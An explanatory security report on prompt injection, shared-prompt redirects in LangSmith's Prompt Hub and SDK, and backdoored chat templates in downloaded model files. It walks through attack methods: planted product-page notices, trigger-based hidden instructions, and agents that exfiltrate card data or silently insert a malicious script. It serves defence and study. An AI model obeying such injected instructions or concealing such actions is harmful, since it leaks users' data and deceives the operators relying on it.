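# Prompts as a security concern in shared, embedded and agent-connected AI systems

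## How prompts gain authority in deployed AI systems

A prompt is any text that someone gives a language model to steer its output. In the simplest case, a person types a one-off question and reads the answer. In commercial software, a developer writes standing instructions for the model, a supplier describes the functions the model may call, and the program pastes in emails, web pages or files for the model to process. Developers also copy prompts from public libraries and load them into agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database search, a payment service or a command line.

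The wording of a prompt is a security matter. If an agent can issue refunds, anyone who can write or alter text that reaches its model may gain some control over refunds. Passwords do little to prevent this, because that person does not have to log in to the system that acts on the text.

### How an application assembles a context

The context is everything the model reads for one response, and the application rebuilds it for each request. It usually opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions from a developer or operator. The application then adds tool definitions, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of accepted arguments, followed by the conversation so far.

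Many applications insert the user's words into a prompt template, a reusable prompt with slots that software fills at run time. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one from pyspark-ai, an open-source data tool. The template has slots for column names, the user's query and a list of Google search results. The program supplies the column names and the user types the query, but the search results contain the words of whoever wrote the pages that Google found.

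Adding search results in this way is a form of retrieval, in which the application finds passages relevant to the question in a company's files or on the web and adds them to the context. Similarly, when the model's output calls for a tool, the application runs it and appends the result to the conversation for the model to process on its next turn.

Prompt templates often have slots for outside material. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) classified the slots in 2,163 templates from open-source projects and found that 50.9% of the templates had a slot for a document or other main content, while 24.5% had one for a user's question. The data end in January 2024, and the classification relied partly on a language model that was correct in 81% of a small checked sample. The figures also don't show who wrote the inserted text, since the "document" may be the user's own code.

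In coding agents, the user may write only a tiny share of the context. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and captured the first request that each release sent to its main model. In one request from Anthropic's Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the text. Real users will contribute more, since this was a five-word test prompt in an empty folder, but the agent's interface generally does not show them the rest of the request. The system prompt can itself have several authors. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, the agent Pi builds its system prompt from a persona, a tool list, guidance snippets that come with each tool, a file from the user's project, an index of available skills, the date and the working directory.

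Before the model runs, the application has a record of where each piece of text came from. It holds a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant". A small program called a chat template joins these messages into a single text, with markers showing where each one begins and ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the word fragments on which the model operates. The model computes the next token from all the tokens before it, including those that mark roles. The role markers affect the output because developers train models to rank the sources of instructions, but training only makes some outputs more likely than others and doesn't rule any out. An operating system, by contrast, blocks writes to a protected file however the request is worded.

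Message roles don't reliably show who wrote the text. As Paixão and colleagues describe, agents put some of their own text in messages with the user's role, and tool definitions have no role.

### A support agent with five authors

In an invented example, an online shop lets outside sellers list goods and runs a customer-support agent. The agent has tools to look up orders, refund up to £100 without a person's approval, and send email from the shop's account. Its tool permissions are the actions it can take and the data it can access through these tools. A customer asks whether she can return a lamp that arrived with a cracked shade. The context for the agent's reply contains text from five authors.

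| Author | Text | What it could make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's developer | The system prompt, with the returns policy | Grant or refuse refunds in every conversation |
| A stranger who published a template in a public prompt library | The wording around the customer's question | Anything the developer's text could do, since the template is part of every request |
| The supplier of the refund tool | The tool's description | Refund when nothing is owed, or pass the tool order data that it does not need |
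| The customer | Her message, and a delivery note from checkout that comes back inside the order record | Refund undamaged goods, or reveal someone else's order |
| The seller of the lamp | The product page, which the application retrieves | Deny a valid return, or email the customer's details to the seller |

The shop intended only its developer to set policy. But the seller, who is allowed to edit the product page, could add an official-looking notice directing support assistants to send the buyer's details to a "warranty" address. When the customer asks about the lamp, the application retrieves the page and places the notice in the context beside the shop's own instructions. If the model then calls the email tool, the mail server receives a valid request from the shop's account and delivers the message.

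A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of a system and should be checked. This shop has one between the product page and the context but doesn't check the data that crosses it. The delivery note is harder to recognize as untrusted because it comes from the shop's own order database and so looks like the shop's data, though the customer typed it.

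### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The seller's trick is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions the text's author had no authority to give. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". A Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month, and the programmer Simon Willison popularized the term that September. The early demonstrations were direct injections, in which the attacker typed the hostile text into the application. For example, an application might ask the model to translate whatever the user entered, and the user would enter an instruction to do something else.

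Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). The attacker puts instructions into content that the model will later process, such as a web page or an email, and never interacts with the application directly. Direct injection mostly threatens the developer whose rules the user wants to escape. The indirect form widened the problem considerably because the victim can be a user who has done nothing unusual.

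The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's values separately and the database never interprets a value as a command.

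In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because it suggests that they have similar remedies. The remedy for SQL injection enforces a database's distinction between commands and values, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by filtering suspicious text, marking outside material or training the model to prefer its instructions. In his view, these measures try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He bases this argument on how the models work, not on measurements, and he hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). Still, it seems reasonable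 to expect anyone who sells a complete fix to prove that it works.

David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The seller cannot read the shop's orders or send mail in its name, but the agent can, and the seller gets it to do both for him. In ordinary software, a programmer can repair a confused deputy, for instance by making the program check on whose behalf each request is made. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nothing inside the model reliably performs that check. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses both comparisons, grouping prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks and also mapping it to the catalogue entry for SQL injection. This classification is harmless unless a developer infers the remedy from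 the label.

A deputy that will sometimes be confused must have limited authority. The principle of least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task requires. The shop could restrict order lookup to the signed-in customer's orders and let the email tool write only to the address on her account. Ordinary code would enforce both limits, so the seller's sentence would fail even if the model followed it completely. David C recommends this kind of safeguard over attempts to keep hostile text out, and advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.

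Some tasks need wide permissions, and a support agent is of little use if it cannot issue refunds. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. In the example, the agent would lose the refund and email tools after reading the seller's page. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop the agent from refunding a lamp after reading about it, unless the shop splits the work into steps with separate permissions.

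### Which prompts belong to the security perimeter

A prompt can affect people other than its author when it is shared, embedded or agent-connected. A shared prompt is one that its author publishes for others to reuse, and it may include software settings as well as text for the model. An embedded prompt ships inside a program or with a model, so people run it without having seen it. An agent-connected prompt goes to a model that can act through tools. The same prompt can be all three, for example when a developer finds a template in a library, builds it into a product and later gives the product a tool for issuing refunds.

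The security perimeter consists of all the components whose compromise lets an attacker affect what the system protects. A prompt belongs inside it when someone who rewrote the text could cause something the owner wants to prevent. This depends on how the prompt is used as well as what it says. A template for summarising complaints carries little risk in a chat window, where the model has no tools and a person reads the summary with some care. In the shop's agent, a change to the same template could cause the agent to move money. A prompt can also pose a risk when the model has no tools. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose model scores job applications, and an applicant who hides an instruction to approve him in his CV. The model only produces a score, but the recruiter relies on it to choose whom to interview.

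When a team adds a tool to an existing assistant, every prompt already in it gains authority, including those that nobody examined closely because they could do no harm at the time. The owner therefore has to review the prompts again whenever the assistant's permissions change.

### How developers store, change and check prompts

For code that can do damage, programmers have long kept records of who changed it and why, and tested it before release. Studies of public repositories suggest that they do less of this for prompts.

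*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri et al., 2025) covers 24,800 prompts from 92 repositories that hold prompts and no program code. Of these prompts, 2,507 (10.1%) were exact duplicates, including 661 copied across repositories. Eight repositories held about 91% of the prompts, so the duplication rate mostly describes a few large collections. A copy does not change when its original does, so a correction or warning may never reach it. Five of the 67 repositories that serve as general collections named authors in some form, and the researchers could hardly verify those names. The collections therefore offer almost no evidence of who made a prompt or whether it has changed since (its provenance).

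The best evidence on prompts inside working software comes from Tafreshipour and colleagues, who traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories. Among the edits to identifiable parts of a prompt, 60% touched the instructions and constraints that guide the model's behaviour, which an attacker would want to edit. Yet only 204 of the 931 accompanying commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt at all. Of those, 142 were no more specific than "Update prompts", and only 62, about 7% of the total, explained what had changed or why. Such a history would give a maintainer little help in finding a hostile edit. The percentages are estimates because the researchers used a language model to find the relevant messages. They also tried to test whether documented changes had the intended effect, but found usable test cases or example inputs in only 7 of 101 projects.

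The makers of coding agents appear to explain their changes more often. Paixão and colleagues found a direct explanation for 48% of the changes they examined in four open-source agents, but they counted changes differently, so the two rates are not comparable.

There is less evidence on how prompts are reviewed. Li and colleagues point out that GitHub has automated quality gates for code but none for prompts. This shows a gap in the tools, though a team may still have a second person read each prompt. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that the rules developers write for an AI coding editor mention code quality and maintainability fairly often but security comparatively little, which suggests that security is not a high priority for them.

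*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 74 software professionals, in which only 11% regularly reused prompts and 46% never did. The respondents were recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, and the questions covered prompts that people write for their own programming work. If the answers are typical, people are more likely to encounter someone else's prompt inside a product or an agent than to paste one in by hand.

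### What security advisories record

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines how these weaknesses appear in practice, using GitHub advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities in software packages. A keyword search of advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 found 295 that referred to language-model components. The researchers excluded 35 that affected unrelated packages, randomly sampled 100 of the remaining 260, and labelled each by hand using the ten risk categories of OWASP, a community project on software security.

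| Risk category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised models, data, tools or dependencies) | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 1 |

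The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories carried several labels. Ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also involved excessive agency. The researchers describe a recurring path in which an attacker's text shapes the arguments of a tool call, the program fails to check the model's output, and a component that can execute commands receives that output. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the support example, but found in published packages.

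The underlying programming errors were old ones, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. The most common errors across all 295 advisories were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe loading of data (22). Least privilege and input checks would have been sound advice for these packages before language models existed.

The figures count reported flaws in open-source packages, so they cannot be used as a rate of attack. They leave out flaws that vendors disclosed elsewhere, and a keyword search misses advisories that use other words. The supply-chain category is also broad. Its 44 cases include ordinary bugs in third-party components, such as missing authentication, along with any that resemble sabotage.

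GitHub's records also have no field for whether a model was involved, which makes some of the most relevant cases hard to find. One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a library for using language models in text processing, where an attacker could exploit the handling of prompt templates to run arbitrary code. The advisory is accurately classified as code injection, but someone searching the database by type of weakness would not learn that the attack came through a prompt.

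## LangSmith Prompt Hub: shared prompts that configure software

The spacy-llm flaw was a bug in how a program handled prompt templates, but on some platforms a prompt can change a program's settings by design. LangSmith is a platform for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. Its users share prompts in a public library called the Prompt Hub or LangChain Hub. LangSmith's maker, LangChain, also makes a widely used open-source framework of the same name. LangChain's *Manage prompts* describes the public prompts as "user-generated and unverified" and tells readers to use them at their own risk.

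Researchers have reported two ways to abuse the settings in these prompts. One worked through LangSmith's website, and the other through the code that developers use to load prompts into their programs.

### What a developer downloads

An application can fetch, or "pull", a prompt from the library using LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. It passes the prompt's name to the `pull_prompt` method. According to LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically*, the name is enough for a private prompt, but a public one also requires the publisher's handle, in the form `owner/name`.

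The SDK receives a manifest, a structured description of the prompt and of the software objects needed to use it. The documentation includes a short manifest for a joke generator, which contains the wording ("tell me a joke about {topic}"), the name of the slot, and the name of the LangChain class that turns them into a working template. Publishers can also store a model's settings with the prompt, so that other people run it on the model the publisher intended.

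| Part of the manifest | Ordinary use | What a hostile publisher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Give the model its task | Add instructions that change the application's behaviour |
| Model name and parameters | Select and tune a suitable model | Change the application's behaviour without touching the wording |
| Server address | Send requests to a company's own model server | Send them to the publisher's server |
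| Serialized objects | Rebuild the template and its settings in another program | Create objects with settings of the publisher's choosing |
| References to secrets | Fill in a password or key from the user's machine | Read the machine's environment variables, if the developer has allowed it |

Serialization turns an object in a running program into data that can be stored or sent. Deserialization reads that data and rebuilds the object. LangChain's format marks serialized objects with a key named "lc", according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). When the SDK finds one, it looks up the named class and creates an object with the arguments in the manifest. If the object is a client, the component that sends requests to a model, one of those arguments can be the server's address.

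The publisher can use only objects from the SDK's list of permitted classes. LangChain's security advisory does not claim that an attacker can run arbitrary code, as deserialization flaws in other software often allow. The danger comes from permitted objects with malicious settings. LangChain's reference page for the method, *pull_prompt*, therefore tells developers to treat pulled prompts as "executable configuration, not plain text".

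### One request through a redirected application

Suppose the developer of the online shop's support agent finds a well-written customer-service template in the library. The publisher has stored a familiar OpenAI model with it but set the server address to his own machine. By default, the SDK leaves out stored model settings, and the developer's own code would supply the model and its address. But she wants the recommended model too, so she turns on the `include_model` option.

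When the application starts, the SDK pulls the manifest and creates the template and a client that points to the publisher's server. The client needs an API key, the secret string that identifies the shop to OpenAI and lets OpenAI bill it. The manifest doesn't have to contain or request the key, because many model clients automatically look for one in environment variables, settings that the operating system makes available to programs. Developers commonly keep keys there. LangChain warns that a client built from a manifest may do this even when the developer has told the SDK not to fill in secrets that the manifest names.

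A customer then asks about her broken lamp. The application puts her message into the template, adds the shop's system prompt, her order record and the lamp's product page, and passes the result to the client. The client sends all of it to the publisher's server, along with the shop's API key. The server keeps a copy, forwards the request to OpenAI and returns the answer. The customer gets a correct reply, and nobody at the shop sees an error.

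The publisher now has the customer's question and order details, the shop's internal instructions, and a key he can use elsewhere until the shop cancels it. The advisory on the SDK, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026), lists prompt contents, system prompts, retrieved context, model parameters and provider credentials among the data that a redirected request may disclose.

All of the template's wording can be harmless. The model receives an ordinary request and answers it properly, so there is no prompt injection. Someone who reviewed only the text would approve it, and a filter that searches prompts for suspicious instructions would find none. The application fails because it sends confidential data wherever a stranger's file specifies.

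The publisher's server could also change the model's answers on their way back. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* mentions fraud and incorrect automated decisions as possible results. The risk is greater for an agent, because its tool calls arrive in the model's reply. The publisher could add a refund request to the reply without having to persuade the model to make one. The shop's £100 limit would still hold if ordinary code enforced it.

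### AgentSmith: the attack through the website

Noma Security, an AI security company, demonstrated a redirect of this kind on LangSmith's website and named it AgentSmith. LangSmith has a testing page, the Playground, where a "Proxy Provider" setting let users run prompts on any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. This is useful for running prompts on a model on the developer's own computer, for example, as LangChain's *Connect to an OpenAI compliant model provider/proxy* shows.

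Noma's researchers, Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal, found that a publisher could save a hostile server address in this setting and share the prompt publicly. The Hacker News describes two ways the address could then expose a victim's data. A visitor who clicked "Try It" and typed a message would send the message, any attached files and their OpenAI API key through the publisher's server. If the visitor cloned the prompt into an organisation's workspace, the address was copied too, and the leak could continue for as long as people there used the copy. With a stolen key, the attacker could get into the victim's OpenAI account, run up charges or exhaust the organisation's quota.

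Noma reported the flaw to LangChain on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. The flaw became public in June 2025. Its severity score was 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News, LangChain changed its backend and added a warning for anyone who tries to clone a prompt that has a custom proxy. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* also mentions a permanent banner on the description pages of such prompts.

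The flaw has no CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a publicly known vulnerability. It was in a hosted service, so customers had no update to install, but the patch could not cancel keys that had already leaked. In *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025), Thomas Richards of the security firm Black Duck advises anyone who used a malicious proxy to replace their keys and check their logs.

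LangChain said that the flaw affected only the small subset of users who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", and that private agents and the core platform were unaffected. This is probably accurate about where the flaw was, but it is not very reassuring. People visit a prompt library to try strangers' prompts, and those who clicked "Try It" had not chosen to send their keys to a stranger. Cloning a malicious prompt could also expose colleagues who had never opened the public library.

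Noma's researchers demonstrated a working attack, though their statement that the vulnerability "exploited unsuspecting users" sounds like a report of real theft. Hackread reports that neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence of active exploitation. This is only partly reassuring, because a victim whose replies looked normal would have had little reason to report anything.

### CVE-2026-45134: the attack through the SDK

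The 2024 fix did not settle the matter for programs that load prompts through the SDK. In May 2026 LangChain published an advisory, now numbered CVE-2026-45134, for a flaw that a researcher using the name Moaaz-0x had reported. The SDK handled a stranger's manifest exactly as it handled one from the caller's own organisation. GCVE gives three conditions, all of which had to be true for an application to be at risk:

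1. It pulled a public prompt by its `owner/name` identifier.
2. An untrusted or compromised account had published or modified that prompt.
3. The application used the prompt without independently checking its contents.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) lists every version of the Python SDK before 0.8.0 as affected and gives a severity of 7.1. It rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high and possible data tampering as low. The low tampering rating seems to suit a chat application better than an agent, which can act on a changed reply.

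From Python version 0.8.0 and JavaScript version 0.6.0, the SDK blocks pulling public prompts by `owner/name` unless the developer passes an option called `dangerously_pull_public_prompt`. The advisory says to use this option only after reviewing and trusting the contents, "not merely the publishing account". Even if the publisher is well known and honest, an attacker who takes over the account can change the prompt under the same name.

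Reviewing a prompt once is not enough if the application keeps following the latest version. Since version 0.7.0, the Python SDK has kept pulled prompts in memory. By default, it treats them as out of date after five minutes and fetches them again in the background. An application that calls `pull_prompt` for every request could start using a publisher's edit within minutes, without anyone at the company deploying anything. LangChain recommends pinning external prompts to a commit, which is a saved version with its own identifier. Later edits create new commits, so the application stays on the reviewed version.

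There is no known exploitation of this flaw either. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded "none" for exploitation on 2 June 2026, and a statistical forecast from 29 September that put the probability of exploitation at about 0.3%. Wiz's *CVE-2026-45134* reported no public exploit code at the time of disclosure, but Wiz generated that page with AI, so it is weak evidence. The reasons to take the flaw seriously are how the SDK worked and Noma's earlier demonstration of the same kind of redirect.

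### What the two fixes changed

The 2024 warnings work only if a person reads them and understands what a proxy can see. They suit a website, where someone views the page before cloning a prompt, but nobody sees them when a program pulls a prompt automatically. The SDK kept loading public manifests without any warning for about 18 months after LangChain fixed the website.

The 2026 fix is stronger because if a developer does nothing, the pull fails and no data leaves. The option that allows the pull also has an alarming name, which code reviewers can notice and search for. But the option doesn't check anything in the manifest. A developer whose program stops working after an update can add it in a few seconds without reading the prompt, and the stranger's settings then load much as they did before.

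Neither fix, as described, limits where a manifest may send traffic. LangChain treats custom addresses as a supported feature, and companies with their own model servers need them. LangChain could perhaps have kept the feature but required the developer to approve each new address. Developers can set a similar limit with a firewall that lets the application contact only approved model providers. This would block the redirect in the shop example even if nobody had noticed the address in the manifest. It would not stop hostile wording, which reaches the model through the approved provider.

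### Prompts from inside the organisation

The new option doesn't apply to prompts that an application pulls from its own organisation. This is sensible for everyday use, since most teams would find a warning on every internal prompt a nuisance, but it means the SDK relies on the organisation's accounts and keys to keep outsiders from editing those prompts.

An attacker who steals a LangSmith API key or a team member's account may be able to push a new version of an internal prompt. The application then pulls it by its usual name, and the SDK builds any permitted objects the manifest describes. This can cause the same redirect as before, but without an outside account's handle in the code to raise suspicion. GCVE reproduces LangChain's position that the SDK can't protect against this, and that customers are responsible for securing keys, managing access and reviewing prompts before deployment.

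Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes several leaked LangSmith keys that Wiz found in code and settings files, including some with management permissions for LangChain's own organisation. Wiz mentions access to monitoring data and member lists, but does not report that anyone used the keys to alter a prompt. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* describes a LangSmith flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that could let an attacker take over the account of a logged-in user who followed a malicious link. LangChain fixed its cloud service by 15 December 2025 and released a patch on 20 December for customers who run LangSmith on their own servers.

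LangSmith's version controls offer some protection, depending on how the application refers to the prompt. Many teams pull prompts by a tag such as `production`, which they can move from one commit to another without changing their code. By default, any workspace user with the tagging permission can move the tag. LangChain's "Owners only" mode restricts this to named people. The mode covers tags and deletion, so it does little to protect an application that pulls the latest version. Pinning to a commit is safer than either method, but each prompt update then requires a code change. The update goes through the same review as the rest of the program, as LangChain recommends.

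Other channels also deliver strangers' instructions to software, including redistributed model files and public registries of skills (folders of instructions that agents load).

### CVE-2026-34070: an ordinary flaw in a prompt loader

Some vulnerabilities involve prompts only because the faulty code handles them. LangChain had older functions, including `load_prompt`, that built a prompt from a configuration file. The configuration could name another file that held the template's text. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026), the functions did not check whether that file was outside the folder where it belonged. If an application accepted configurations from its users, an attacker could use one to read other files on the server. This weakness, called path traversal, was familiar in web servers long before language models.

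The loader accepted only `.txt` files for templates and `.json` or `.yaml` files for examples. Attackers could still steal a good deal, since programs often store settings in JSON and YAML files. The attack does not depend on how a model behaves, because the loader reads the file before any model runs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 and lists version 1.2.22 as the fix. According to Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, the repaired functions reject suspicious paths unless the developer explicitly allows them. LangChain has told developers to move to newer functions.

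## Chat templates: instructions hidden in downloaded model files

People who download a language model to run on their own machines also receive a chat template, which is code that assembles the text the model reads. Someone who alters the template can add instructions to that text without changing the model or the application. Most people who download a model never look at its template, whereas a developer who pulls a prompt from LangSmith's public library at least knows that a stranger wrote it.

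### What a chat template does

A chat model is trained on conversations in a certain format. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, says in its documentation that two models may use different markers even if they were built from the same base model. With the wrong format, a model gives worse answers or none at all, so developers publish a template with each model.

Most templates are written in Jinja2, a general-purpose language for generating text, with conditions, loops and functions for searching strings. The software project NobodyWho points out that templates have to format tool descriptions, tool results and images as well as messages, which makes them much more complicated. Some templates are hundreds of lines long.

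The inference engine, the program that loads the model and computes its output, must run the template on every request because each request brings a new list of messages.

### From the model's developer to the user

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The files are often too large for ordinary computers, so volunteers make smaller copies by storing each number less precisely, which is called quantization. Quantization can cut a model's size by 50 to 75%, according to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025). Volunteers usually distribute the smaller copies in GGUF, a format that holds weights and metadata in a single file (Hugging Face, *GGUF*). The metadata includes the chat template as ordinary text. Programs such as LM Studio load the template automatically when a user opens the downloaded file.

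*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. These files carry no signature or other proof of who made them or that the template matches the developer's. Many users rely on download counts instead. Volunteers have honest reasons to change a template, such as making the model work with a different program, so a difference from the original is not suspicious in itself.

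### How an altered template works

In Fogel and colleagues' threat model, the attacker downloads a legitimate GGUF file, replaces its chat template and publishes the modified file where others will find it. The attacker doesn't change the weights and needs no access to the training data or the victim's computer.

His template contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. The definition is short:

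$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi,\ T(m)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the list of messages, $m_u$ is the user's most recent message, $T$ is the original template, $T'$ is the altered one, $\tau$ is the trigger phrase and $\pi$ is the hidden instruction. If the user's most recent message contains the trigger phrase, regardless of capitalization, the altered template produces the normal text with the hidden instruction at the top, ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original.

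Suppose the online shop runs its support agent on a downloaded model, and the chat template adds an instruction to mention otters whenever a message contains "rainy day". A customer who asks whether the lamp is dimmable gets an ordinary answer. If she asks whether she can leave it outside on a rainy day, the answer will probably mention otters. She doesn't know she triggered anything, and the repackager doesn't have to do anything at the time.

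The "otherwise" line makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. Until someone uses the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same text as it would with a clean template. The attacker can also pick a phrase that intended victims are likely to use, and one file can contain several triggers for different groups.

### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the largest open-weight models were not included. The researchers ran each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the trigger, because the triggers were polite requests, such as to answer precisely, that might have changed the answers by themselves.

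In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no trigger, but only 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Neither the trigger nor the altered template made much difference on its own. The wrong answers were fluent and confident, and one model said the capital of Australia was Sydney.

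The average hides a wide range. Llama-3.1-70B got almost every question wrong (0.2% correct), while Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% correctly.

In the second experiment, a request for references triggered an instruction to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included a visible link in 90% of answers, a link hidden in a comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. But the smallest Llama model gave the visible link in only 39% of answers, and Llama-3.1-8B never produced the encoded one. No model included the link without the trigger.

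Changing the inference engine made little difference. Accuracy under attack stayed below 10% in every test on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. These tests covered only three of the eighteen models, but the result is unsurprising because all four engines run the same template before the model starts.

Within both the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack. The researchers argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit because the hidden text looks like a legitimate system prompt. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. Part of their evidence is a comparison with SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures when models refuse requests and is a rather indirect test of how well they follow instructions.

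Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which sells software that detects altered templates and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Their co-authors work for Fujitsu. The team has, however, published its code and results for others to check.

### Tests on agents

The same researchers then ran 3,868 episodes on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the wrong account or using a tool the attacker had added.

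| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

*Share of episodes in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal with the altered template. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was at most 0.8%.*

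The agent results are less uniform than those for factual questions. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B often chose the attacker's tool even with a clean template, and the trigger only modestly affected Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low AgentDojo rate to how it reasons before acting, not to any safety feature. In nearly half of the failed attacks, the model's written reasoning dealt only with the user's task, and in another 28% the model ran out of space before taking any action. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two models because their hidden instructions contained ready-made tool calls and Qwen3-8B's did not.

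Three of the four defences tested, all of which come with the benchmarks, had little or no effect. The fourth, a warning in the prompt against following injected instructions, reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Two further demonstrations used unmodified versions of popular open-source programs. The first paired browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, with a version of Qwen3-14B. Card-payment labels in the latest message triggered the attack, so the user didn't have to type anything in particular. In all four runs that reached the checkout of a mock shop, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase and reported success. The card details were invented. According to the published setup notes, the researchers gave the engine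 the altered template as a separate file, so this demonstration shows what a malicious template can do but doesn't test delivering one inside a downloaded model file.

The second was OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, where the trigger was a common request to prepare an application for release. Over five runs with the trigger phrase, the agent did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the web page it was building, without mentioning it. The script would run for anyone who later opened the page, so the attack could harm people who never used the model. Five runs without the phrase produced clean code, though ten runs in total is a small sample.

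### BadTemplate: a second version of the attack

In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China reached similar conclusions with a simpler method. They altered the template that comes with a model's tokenizer rather than one inside a GGUF file. On every request, their template adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to put any text containing a certain word or phrase into a category the attacker chooses.

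In the GGUF attack, code in the template searches for the trigger. BadTemplate relies on the model to detect it, so the hidden sentence is always in the context and can affect ordinary requests. The sentence usually did little harm, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77% to 52% when the trigger was a single word.

The researchers tested the attack on six open models and five sets of texts, including film reviews and news stories. Part of each set already belonged to the attacker's category, so an attack with no effect would score 50% when there were two categories and about 17% when there were six. With a single trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B put 99.6% of film reviews in the attacker's category but only 35.6% of product reviews. Mistral-Small put 16.6% of product reviews in that category, which means the attack failed.

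The attack worked much better on three models that the researchers treated as closed, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with success rates between 91% and 100%. An outsider can't change the template of a model that runs on its provider's servers, so Wang and colleagues put the sentence into the system prompt themselves. This part of the study tests how models respond to the sentence, not a way to attack those services. The results are consistent with Fogel and colleagues' view that models that follow instructions well are more exposed. Both teams also found that text in the system prompt's position has a strong influence, and Wang and colleagues measured a weaker effect when they moved the sentence to the user's message.

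### Why filters on user input miss the added text

The hidden text is a prompt injection, but most defences against prompt injection check a different part of the context. A filter on user input checks the customer's message before the application sends it to the inference engine. In the otter example, that message is a harmless question about a lamp. The engine adds the hidden instruction to the context later, when it runs the template.

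Defences that mark web pages and tool results as untrusted have the same limitation, because the hidden instruction appears at the top of the context, where the operator's rules normally go.

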